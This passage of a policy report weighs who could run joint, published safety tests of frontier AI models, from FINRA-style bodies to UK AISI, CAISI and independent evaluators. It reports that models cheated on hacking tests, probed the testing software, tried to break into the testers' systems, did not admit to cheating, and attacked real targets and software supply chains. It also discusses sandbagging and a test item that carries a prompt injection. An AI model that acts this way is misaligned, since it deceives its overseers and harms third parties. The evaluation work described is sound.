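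Averaging the five tests would put B first with 7%, followed by A with 8.6% and C with 10%. It would also count help with a biological weapon as no worse than flattery. A separate limit for each test avoids this but still needs a margin of error. If the limit for hacking help were 5%, B and C would clearly exceed it. A's result would be unclear because its interval runs from about 3.7% to 8.3%. The plan should already specify how many more prompts to run in that case. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, similarly asks developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they had registered that interpretation publicly or with a credible third party.

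### When a lab launches a new model before the release date

Suppose the labs freeze their models on 1 March and the body plans to publish on 12 April. On 5 April, lab B launches a new model. Such clashes would be common. If three labs each launched a model every 13 weeks on unrelated schedules, the chance of at least one launch in a given six-week period would be about 84%. Cutting the period to two weeks would lower the chance to about 39%, but would leave little time to run the tests and check for errors.

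Postponing the release would let any lab delay bad news by launching a new model. Replacing B's old model with the new one would be worse, because B could erase a poor result it had already seen during the error check. The body should publish on 12 April as planned, with the version, the test dates and a note on whether customers can still use the old model. Many customers probably will still use it, since companies often keep older models available for software that depends on them.

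B would want to say that the new model had fixed the problems, as OpenAI said of GPT-5 in 2025. B could say so, but the contract would require it to add that the body had not yet tested the new model. The body would then run the same tests on the new model and publish the results in a dated supplement. It would do this for every major launch by every lab, whether or not the lab asked. If retesting were optional, labs would request it only for models they expected to do well.

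Researchers have already used a fixed plan on models that did not exist when they wrote it. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), they registered their data, settings and rules on 25 March 2026, then applied them to six models released later by xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, starting with Grok 4.20.

For a safety test, the body should also hold back some of its questions from the first round, then use them alongside the old ones in the supplement. By the time B's new model arrived, B would have seen its earlier results and could have trained on the weaknesses they revealed. That is welcome if the model has become safer in general, but the score would mislead readers if the model had only learned to handle similar prompts. If the new model improved much more on the old questions than on the new ones, the report could warn readers that B had probably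 trained for the test.

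## Could an industry-funded body run the tests?

AI developers could pay for joint tests if they gave up control over them. American brokerage firms already pay for their own regulator, FINRA, and several AI leaders want a similar body for frontier models. Some of their plans include common tests, but none, as described so far, includes publishing competitors' results together.

### How FINRA works

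The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that writes and enforces rules for its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Mark Thomas (2026) explains how this system works and proposes copying it for AI.

A brokerage firm has to join FINRA to trade, and its brokers have to register, whereas a company that wants to list its shares can choose between stock exchanges with different rules. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and industry fees cover its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry, so the firms do not control the board.

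A minor change to FINRA's rules takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it while the public comments. A major change needs public comment and the SEC's approval first, which often takes a few months. FINRA also inspects its members and can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or permanently bar it from the business. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

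FINRA publishes its disciplinary actions against named firms but keeps its routine inspection reports confidential. It has no equivalent of a bank stress test, where the regulator publishes every firm's results on the same day. Copying FINRA would therefore settle who has to join and who pays, but not how to publish the results.

### Plans from Hassabis, Amodei and Altman

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would set benchmarks and keep them up to date. A model that reached certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and the body would encourage its developer to publish technical details, vet key staff, guard against hackers and spend enough on safety research. The benchmarks would cover areas such as cybersecurity and biology, according to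 SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry if models became too dangerous.

Labs would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass it before being released in the United States. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) gives the period as at least 30 days, but the essay's wording is "up to 30 days". Under that wording, a lab could submit its model three days before launch, which would leave the testers almost no time.

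Fortune considers the voluntary start politically astute, because the Trump administration has repeatedly said that it does not want to license AI models. But a voluntary start means somebody has to decide later when the tests are good enough to become compulsory. If the labs had a say, one that had just failed the tests could argue that they were not ready.

Google had made a similar suggestion in June, when its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* recommended an industry-funded "frontier AI regulatory organization" under federal oversight. It gave FINRA and the body that sets reliability rules for the North American power grid as examples. Walker (2026) writes in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* that this organisation would set standards and verify voluntary audits, whereas Hassabis wants his body to review the models itself.

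Competitors welcomed Hassabis's plan. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful" and Elon Musk called it "a good starting point", according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. But Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published their own plans, and Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* finds that the three men disagree about how much power government should have.

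Amodei wants a federal agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which has to certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. From its first day, the agency could block the release of an AI model. Altman wants an American-led international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. The forum would certify countries and companies, and those that complied would get access to frontier models and markets.

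An agency with Amodei's powers would have the best chance of getting every developer into a joint test, because it could make the test a condition of release. But a developer that feared a ban would have more reason to train its model to hide dangerous abilities during the test and to challenge the result in court. Developers have less reason to do either under a voluntary scheme, but the one with the most dangerous model can decline to take part.

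### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without the federal oversight they had wanted. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in September that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had not announced a launch by early December.

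The federal version had seemed close. Days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to Thomas's July article for Lawfare. A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan. In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, 李 (2026) blames public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

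According to 李, besides setting testing standards and accrediting auditors, the Authority would support outside tests of models before release and set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also specify how labs should carry out their existing voluntary promises.

The companies had not decided whether the Authority would also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but members of the working group doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models. Some wanted to add to CAISI's tests, and nobody had settled how the two organisations would divide the work.

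Enforcement is also unsettled. Without a law behind it, the Authority might expel a lab that broke the rules, but the lab could keep selling its models. In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* had called for "more than voluntary commitments".

The working group's candidates for senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. Its candidates for scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list. These candidates could give the Authority expertise and public standing, but METR depends on the labs for access to their models, and Christiano would have a conflict of interest in any decision about OpenAI.

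The Authority may also be too late for the first round of audits. Frontier developers are due to hire their auditors by the end of December, probably before the Authority has accredited any.

### Thomas's plan for the Frontier Model Forum

Thomas proposed a supervised self-regulatory organisation in April 2026, before the companies published their plans. He would build it on the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to share safety research and good practice. One of the Forum's original aims was to enable independent, standardised evaluations. Thomas says every major frontier lab except Musk's xAI is a member.

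Thomas begins with competition, arguing that a lab that spends longer on safety releases its models later, loses customers and may then lose the investors who pay for its next model. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee because it saw little sense in making promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead", and OpenAI shortened its testing before release. He concludes that membership has to be compulsory, so that no lab can gain by doing less than the others.

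He gives three reasons for having the industry write the rules under government supervision:

- The labs have information about their models that officials lack. An industry-funded body could borrow the labs' staff and pay market wages to people whom a government agency could not afford.
- AI changes faster than Congress or the courts can act, so somebody has to be able to update the tests without new legislation.
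- Some of the possible harms are irreversible. A lawsuit after a catastrophe would come too late, so the tests have to come before release.

Under his plan, Congress would create a new agency to supervise the Forum and would require every AI company above certain thresholds to join. The thresholds could depend on computing power, revenue and research spending. Each member would pay fees and have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. The agency would have the final say on rules and penalties, partly because the US Constitution limits how far Congress can give public powers to private groups.

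Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above a set limit on the Forum's test of biological risk. Its developer would have to run specified further tests and submit the results. If the results were inadequate, the developer would have to add safeguards or keep the model off the market. If it released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the developer. If the Forum did nothing, the agency could sue.

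The Forum could update its benchmarks immediately, and the agency could suspend a change afterwards. This is much faster than legislation. But if the agency had 60 days to object, as the SEC does, and each model had a 30-day review, a lab could take a new test and launch its model a month before the agency suspended the test. The agency would therefore need to approve the list of tests before each joint round of testing began.

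Thomas believes his plan could attract both sides in Washington, because supporters of regulation would get binding rules and the companies would help write them. Congress has so far taken a different approach. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the three main bills of December 2026 would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, with testing by the government or independent organisations.

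### Common tests without a common release date

| Plan | Who could stop a release? | Would labs face common tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Nobody at first, but later a model would have to pass before its US release | Yes, the body would set the benchmarks |
| Amodei | A federal agency, from the first day | He wants outside testing, but accounts of his plan describe no common list |
| Altman | An international forum could withhold certification | He wants shared standards, and in November proposed a common measure of ability |
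| Standards Authority | Nobody, as far as reports show | It would set testing standards but might not run tests |
| Thomas | The Forum, or the agency above it | Yes, the Forum would set benchmarks and follow-up tests |

The bodies that Hassabis and Thomas propose would test each model shortly before its launch, so competitors' results could appear months apart even if the bodies published every result. Either body could fairly easily add a joint release twice a year, since it would already have results from the same tests on several companies' models.

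Altman proposed his common measure in *People must remain in control of the future*, a November post he wrote with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for the company. They want labs to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

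Even a simple measure like perplexity needs a coordinating body to set the rules. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each token, so a lower score is better. Scores aren't directly comparable between models that divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a whole passage a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰⁰, so they predict it equally well. If the first divides the passage into 250 tokens, its perplexity is 2^(500/250), which is 4. If the second divides it into 200 tokens, its perplexity is 2^(500/200), or about 5.7. The first model looks better only because it divides the text into more tokens. A coordinating body could convert the scores to a common unit by averaging per character instead of per token. It would also have to choose the passages and keep them out of the labs' training data.

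### Would the labs control the body they paid for?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to oversee. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, technology policy researchers Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) compare industry-funded AI testing with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that sold bundles of mortgages paid the agencies that rated them, and an agency that gave low ratings risked losing customers to a more generous one. The comparison fits a system in which each lab hires its own auditor better than it fits a single compulsory body, because a lab that disliked that body's results could not switch to another.

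Labs could still influence a single body through its board, its budget and the staff they lent it. Their rivalry would provide some protection, because Anthropic and Google would complain if OpenAI's model got an easier test than theirs. But they would have much less reason to complain about a test that was too easy for every model.

FINRA's predecessor had a similar problem with the Nasdaq stock market, which it ran. In 1994 two economists found that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The dealers were competitors, but they all profited from the wide gap at their customers' expense. After the scandal, the SEC required more diverse governing boards, with seats for the public.

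Funders could also keep awkward subjects out of the tests. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google is helping to define which problems count by proposing a special regulator for frontier risks and leaving other harms mostly to existing law. A joint test limited to weapons, hacking and deception would have missed one of the most embarrassing results of the 2025 exchange, which was that some models came to endorse users' delusions.

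Thomas accepts that capture is a real danger but replies that every form of regulation faces it, including the present system, in which technology companies lobby in private. Under his plan, the organisation would have to propose rules in public, and a government agency could overrule it. He would also use the founding law to fix some of FINRA's faults, such as its spending of the fines it collects, which critics call a conflict of interest.

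This is a good argument for replacing the present system, but it does not show that an industry body would resist capture better than a government institute or an independent non-profit. Thomas's defence also depends on a supervising agency. The Standards Authority would not have one, so the defence does not apply to it.

### A regulator with a dozen members

FINRA has thousands of members, while an AI equivalent would have perhaps a dozen, each with far more political influence than a typical broker. If 12 labs paid equal fees, each would supply about 8% of the budget, compared with about 0.03% for each FINRA member under an equal split. If only its three founders funded the Standards Authority, each would supply a third of the budget, and any of them could threaten the Authority's survival by leaving. Fees required by law would remove that threat.

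A small membership also complicates the board. Thomas would give every member a seat, so with 12 labs, an independent majority would require at least 13 independent directors. A board of 25 could work, but letting the labs elect a few representatives would be simpler.

Thomas agrees that a small membership concentrates power. To counter this, he proposes strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. But he also thinks a dozen companies are easier to watch than 3,000. Bernie Madoff, who ran a huge investment fraud for years, could hide among thousands of brokers, while a frontier lab would get much closer attention from the agency and the public.

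That reply is more convincing about detecting problems than about punishing them. A suspended small broker's customers can move to another broker, but suspending a leading AI model could disrupt millions of users and the businesses whose software relies on it. A regulator might therefore hesitate to suspend one even with good evidence. Publishing a bad score beside the competitors' scores would be a milder penalty that the body could use more readily.

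### Developers outside the group

The companies designing the Standards Authority would also help decide which models it covers. According to 李, the first round would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers, although the Authority's standards could apply to their models later if they became capable enough. Leaving out Meta would matter because its Llama 4 is one of the best-documented cases of selective publication. Thomas's plan would be more likely to include Meta, which belongs to the Frontier Model Forum.

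Some competitors suspect that the leading labs want to protect themselves. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the labs of using safety as cover for a "cartel". Gomez agreed that AI needs rules but objected to letting the dominant companies write them. Cohere has a commercial interest in this dispute, as do the companies it criticises. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complex certification, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

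Thomas replies that regulation is less of a barrier in AI than in finance. A small brokerage may struggle to pay for compliance, but a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing, so the extra expense would hardly keep anyone out. Public comment would also let newcomers and their investors object to unfair rules before they took effect.

His argument works for a company that spends billions on its own model, but less well for a small team that adapts an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. If the threshold for joining were based on spending, the small team would be exempt even if its model were dangerous. Hassabis's threshold, which depends on test scores, would cover the dangerous model but could impose heavy costs on the team. The body could avoid both problems by testing such a model at its own expense.

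Thomas does not discuss open-weight or Chinese developers. Under his main penalty, the Forum could order a company to stop offering a model, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. A developer in China could also ignore an American body unless it wanted to sell in the United States. Altman's plan would put more pressure on foreign developers, but the threat of losing access to American models would matter little to a company with a good model of its own.

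Open weights, however, make a joint test easier, because the body could download the model, test it without the developer's permission, and publish the scores beside the members' results. It could also test many closed models from outside the group through ordinary customer accounts, if the sellers' terms allowed it. Anthropic's simulations of July 2026 included a DeepSeek model although DeepSeek had not joined any agreement. These tests would come after release, and outside developers would have less chance to correct errors, so the body should invite their comments and state which developers had taken part. It would also have to treat outsiders fairly, because a group of American labs that published only the worst results of Chinese competitors would repeat the selective publication that a joint test is meant to prevent.

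### Conditions for taking the industry's money

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would let AI companies pay for much of the system, but money from outside the industry would pay the people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean. The companies would pay for shared testing software, perhaps through MLCommons, and institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing an organisation such as RAND, which has long experience of classified research, with a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

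In a joint test, separate budgets would let the labs pay for the testing without deciding what it measures, because they would not be paying the people who choose the questions and set the limits for failure. Outside funders could pay those people fairly cheaply, since a small team can write standards, while testing large models takes a lot of computing power. Hassabis expects industry to supply most of the money for his proposed body because of the cost of computing power and of hiring leading experts.

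Nguyen and colleagues would also have each lab promise both money and model access for several years in a single agreement, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. The access would include models that the lab used only internally. Without such an agreement, a lab could keep paying in full but punish the body for a critical report by giving it less time with the next model.

They see a danger that FINRA has never faced, because a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and its findings could themselves be military secrets. They propose three levels of disclosure, with ratings for the public, detailed findings for the lab and classified details for officials with security clearance. The body would have to define these levels before its first test, because governments tend to classify more and more when the limits are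 vague.

Staff would also need protection from conflicts of interest, because an evaluator who hopes to work for a lab may hesitate to embarrass it. Nguyen and colleagues want scholarships, stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules that would make evaluation a profession rather than a step towards a job at a lab. The labs could still lend engineers to build the shared software.

Another condition is harder to meet with a joint test. Nguyen and colleagues would certify a company's processes and monitor them continuously, instead of certifying one model's score on one day, because models and tests change so quickly. A joint report gives scores from one period. The body could publish it as a dated comparison, describe its confidence as provisional and refuse to issue safety certificates. Its retests after each major launch would supply some of the monitoring.

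Finally, they want seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and somebody other than the labs to bring the parties together. They argue that the industry can provide most of the missing money and staff but cannot be its own neutral convener. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are designing the Standards Authority themselves, so it does not yet meet that condition.

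## Could governments or independent evaluators run them instead?

A government institute has already come close to running a joint test. In July 2026, UK AISI ran the same hacking tests on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic and published the results in one report. But both companies work with it voluntarily, and two months later the White House asked them to withhold new models from it. Independent evaluators can compare models on sale without a developer's permission, but they need the developer's help to test an unreleased model or switch off a model's filters.

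### Britain's cheating test, July 2026

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tasks in which a model has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system. The model may hack its way to the flag, but only within set limits. UK AISI counted it as cheating if a model took a shortcut to the flag by going outside those limits or breaking an explicit rule. The prompts did not tell any model to cheat.

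An AI monitor read the full record of each run, including the model's actions and any reasoning available, and labelled attempts to cheat. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases they had found by hand. Because it could still miss some attempts, UK AISI treats its rates as minimum figures. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates for 475 runs of each model:

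| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

Anthropic's models have the two lowest rates, but most of the gaps between models could be due to chance. The largest gap, between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview, is 6.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points if the runs were independent. Of the ten possible pairs among the five models, this is the only one whose difference would remain statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. If the runs repeated the same tasks, the margins would probably be wider.

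UK AISI did not use the figures to rank the companies. It found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and concluded that training methods probably matter a great deal. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked machines outside the test or probed the testing software for the answer. When a faulty set-up made one task impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

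Asking the models about their behaviour helped little, because they did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their reasoning was not enough either, because Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any for the actions in question, and UK AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. It left those two out of one analysis, which therefore covered only three of the five models.

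The study had several features of a joint test, including common tasks, one monitor and a single report by an organisation that sells no models, but it covered only two developers and one kind of misbehaviour. It also shows how much checking a host would have to do. UK AISI's staff review records by hand before publishing a score for a model's abilities, and they warn that faster model releases may leave evaluators too little time for this.

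### The White House request, September 2026

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. UK AISI had typically tested new models before release. This time, the White House asked both companies to wait until American officials had tested the models, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Kelly cites Politico, which traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to UK AISI.

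A senior American official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) adds that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

The request did not stop all of UK AISI's work on American models. On 28 September UK AISI published simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such an attack tampers with software that other people's programs depend on. By 11 October the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

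The dispute lasted only a few weeks, but that is longer than some outside testers get with a new model. A British host would need the labs' consent and, in practice, the American government's too. It could reduce the risk by testing only models already on sale, as the 2025 exchange did, but it could not then warn about a dangerous model before its release.

UK AISI still has better access than most outsiders. It has agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and it also works with OpenAI and Anthropic. In one exercise, it ran seven models 122 times on two simulated computer networks with internet access. As a trusted partner, it could also turn off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. During the exercise, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. UK AISI disclosed this and then tightened its security. A host that tests models without filters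 needs very good containment, and another such incident would give a reluctant lab a good excuse not to take part.

### The American centre

CAISI, the main American testing centre, is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is also the title of its official NIST page. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of their models, focusing on risks such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. It also looks for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' models, and its mandate includes working for American "dominance" of international standards, so a Chinese developer would have little reason to regard it as neutral.

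Its record shows the same division. In late 2024, its predecessor and UK AISI jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the two sets of results a month apart. Since 2025, the assessments of individual models that NIST has listed have all been of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Kimi K3. UK AISI took part in the Kimi K3 assessment, which found the model worse at hacking than the leading American closed models. These reports help Americans judge foreign competitors, but they do not show how OpenAI's latest model compares with Anthropic's.

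CAISSI is also short of money and has had unstable leadership. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute is now filling in. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISSI had stopped publishing reports on how safely some AI systems performed. The halt was partial, since NIST's list includes an item on GLM-5.3, which came out on 14 August.

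In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, whose office had reportedly asked the labs to hold models back from Britain. Critics told the Associated Press, in an article carried by ABC News, that politicians might soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and money. Both could happen, but only political interference with the findings would affect whether readers could trust a joint report.

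The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. This makes the government's rules for testing hard to judge. A joint test under secret rules would fail because outsiders could not compare the published results with the list of tests.

### Three international exercises

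UK AISI lists ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members have published three joint exercises. The United States helped lead the first, in 2024, but did not take part in the other two.

The 2024 pilot is the best evidence of how much a score can depend on the tester, because three institutes tested the same model. Singapore AISI reports that on a set of school maths problems, its first score was 89.9% and the American institute's was 96.4%, although both teams showed the model the same eight worked examples. The three institutes compared their code and records, and found differences in how their software extracted the answers and how much reasoning it allowed. After corrections, Singapore's score rose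 to 96.2%.

On a reading test, the model scored 73.3 out of 100 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. Nobody had made a mistake this time, but the American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining its instructions. If each institute had instead tested a different company's model, and the three models were equally good, readers would have seen a gap of more than nine points and probably taken it for a difference between the models. Governments therefore shouldn't divide the labs among themselves, with each testing the companies it knows best.

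The second exercise tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025).

The same members took part in the third exercise, which tested models acting as agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two halves. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of private information, with 79 tasks on each subject, and the UK led tests on hacking. In one kind of task, the agent had to do something harmless, such as read a file, but the file contained an instruction to send the user's data or money to a stranger. The agent passed if it ignored the instruction, and failed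 if it obeyed the instruction or refused the harmless task.

In the hacking tests, scores depended far more on the benchmark than on the model. Under the standard settings, one model solved 67.5% of the tasks in the Intercode benchmark and 10.5% of those in Cybench, a harder benchmark. The other model solved 56.5% and 8.2%. A lab that could choose between the two benchmarks could therefore make the same model look competent or nearly incapable.

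The exercise also produced practical advice on testing costs. Running each task more than five times hardly reduced the uncertainty. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely improved the first model's results, even though it had run out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed. The finding about token limits may already be out of date, since UK AISI later found large gains from much higher limits.

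None of this amounted to a public comparison of companies. Seah and colleagues call the models in the exercise A to F and do not name their developers, explaining that the purpose was to improve testing methods and the scores were secondary. Hiding the names made sense for that purpose, but the exercise therefore offers no evidence on whether governments would publish an embarrassing result about a major company.

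Governments that take part in a joint exercise also don't all have equal control over it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined each member's role in the three exercises and found that the lead institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, but the reports don't record it running a model. They don't record Canada running one either, so national wealth does not fully explain the pattern. Either country may have chosen its role.

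The division of work may have affected quality. In the agent exercise, automatic grading was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya had the Kiswahili speakers who could spot the errors, but it did not control the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues want every participant in future exercises to have direct access to the models, lead part of the work and be free to publish separately.

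That recommendation conflicts with the pilot's lesson that scores are easier to compare when one team runs everything. As a compromise, a single operator could run the main tests and a second institute could repeat a random sample of them on its own equipment. If the second institute's scores differed, the two could look for the cause before publication, as the three institutes did in 2024.

### What a law would add

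The British and American institutes rely on voluntary agreements, so a lab that expects to do badly can stay away. The EU has more power. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access to a model, restrict its sale in Europe, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

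The Commission may evaluate a model only when the developer's documents are not enough to show whether the company has complied with the Act, or when it needs to investigate a serious risk to the EU. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission's powers are weaker over unreleased models. A developer could also delay its European launch.

The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools", which should make their results easier to compare, but it doesn't require them all to take the same tests or to publish their results jointly or on the same day. The Commission also has to protect trade secrets in the information it receives. It could still investigate one risk across several companies and publish a common summary. Its AI Office has some of the necessary experience, because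 it ran models in the 2025 exercise on agents.

In the United States, the regulator proposed in each of the three main bills pending in December 2026 could block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. The bills differ in how closely the government would control a release:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a developer released an advanced model.
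- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Those provisions would not by themselves require the regulator to give competing models the same tests or publish the results together. The MONITOR Act's approval process would probably follow each company's launch schedule, so results would come out months apart, if the regulator published them at all. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would see far more than an ordinary customer, but evaluators at different companies could easily use different methods.

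To create a joint test, Congress would have to add a duty to test and publish, like the one the Dodd-Frank Act places on bank supervisors. The AI law would need to require a common list of tests and set a date for releasing every company's scores. It could let the regulator choose the tests, because any list written into a statute would soon be out of date.

A law could also protect the testers. The US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a draft from June, would establish an American AI centre by statute. That would make the centre harder for an administration to abolish or move, but would not by itself guarantee a competent director or enough money.

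A regulator that can force companies to hand over their models may also be able to keep the findings secret, a drawback that voluntary testing doesn't have. The White House has already kept its testing framework from the public. If a law required testing but not publication, officials would see the results, but everyone else would have to rely on system cards.

### The AI Evaluator Forum

Independent evaluators have no power to compel anyone, but they have begun to agree on conditions for their work. Their association, the AI Evaluator Forum, has set minimum conditions for an independent evaluation in a standard called AEF-1. According to Adan and colleagues, the standard says evaluators need at least the freedom to put their own questions to a model, and ideally a view of its internal workings. They also need enough time and computing power to explore unexpected results, and control over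 the scope, methods and presentation of the findings. METR, SecureBio and the research group Transluce have already used the standard.

In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for outsiders to work inside their firms, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. Signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They want every frontier developer to admit several evaluation organisations and give them access like that of senior employees who do similar work. They also want developers barred from owning evaluators or making payment depend on the findings, and evaluators protected from lawsuits and loss of funding after an unflattering report.

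A coordinating body could copy most of these conditions into its contracts. But the letter covers evaluators who each work inside one company, and its signatories do not ask for common tests across companies. They do want evaluators to explain publicly where they disagree with one another, which would help readers see how much a result depended on the tester.

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has also written about the Forum's ties to the AI industry, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest are full of loopholes. One question on the standard's checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who is discussing a job there, can truthfully answer no.

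Bak-Coleman's main example is METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for this, so METR, to its credit, was apparently more open than the standard's question required. A less careful evaluator could have filled in the same checklist without telling readers about the talks.

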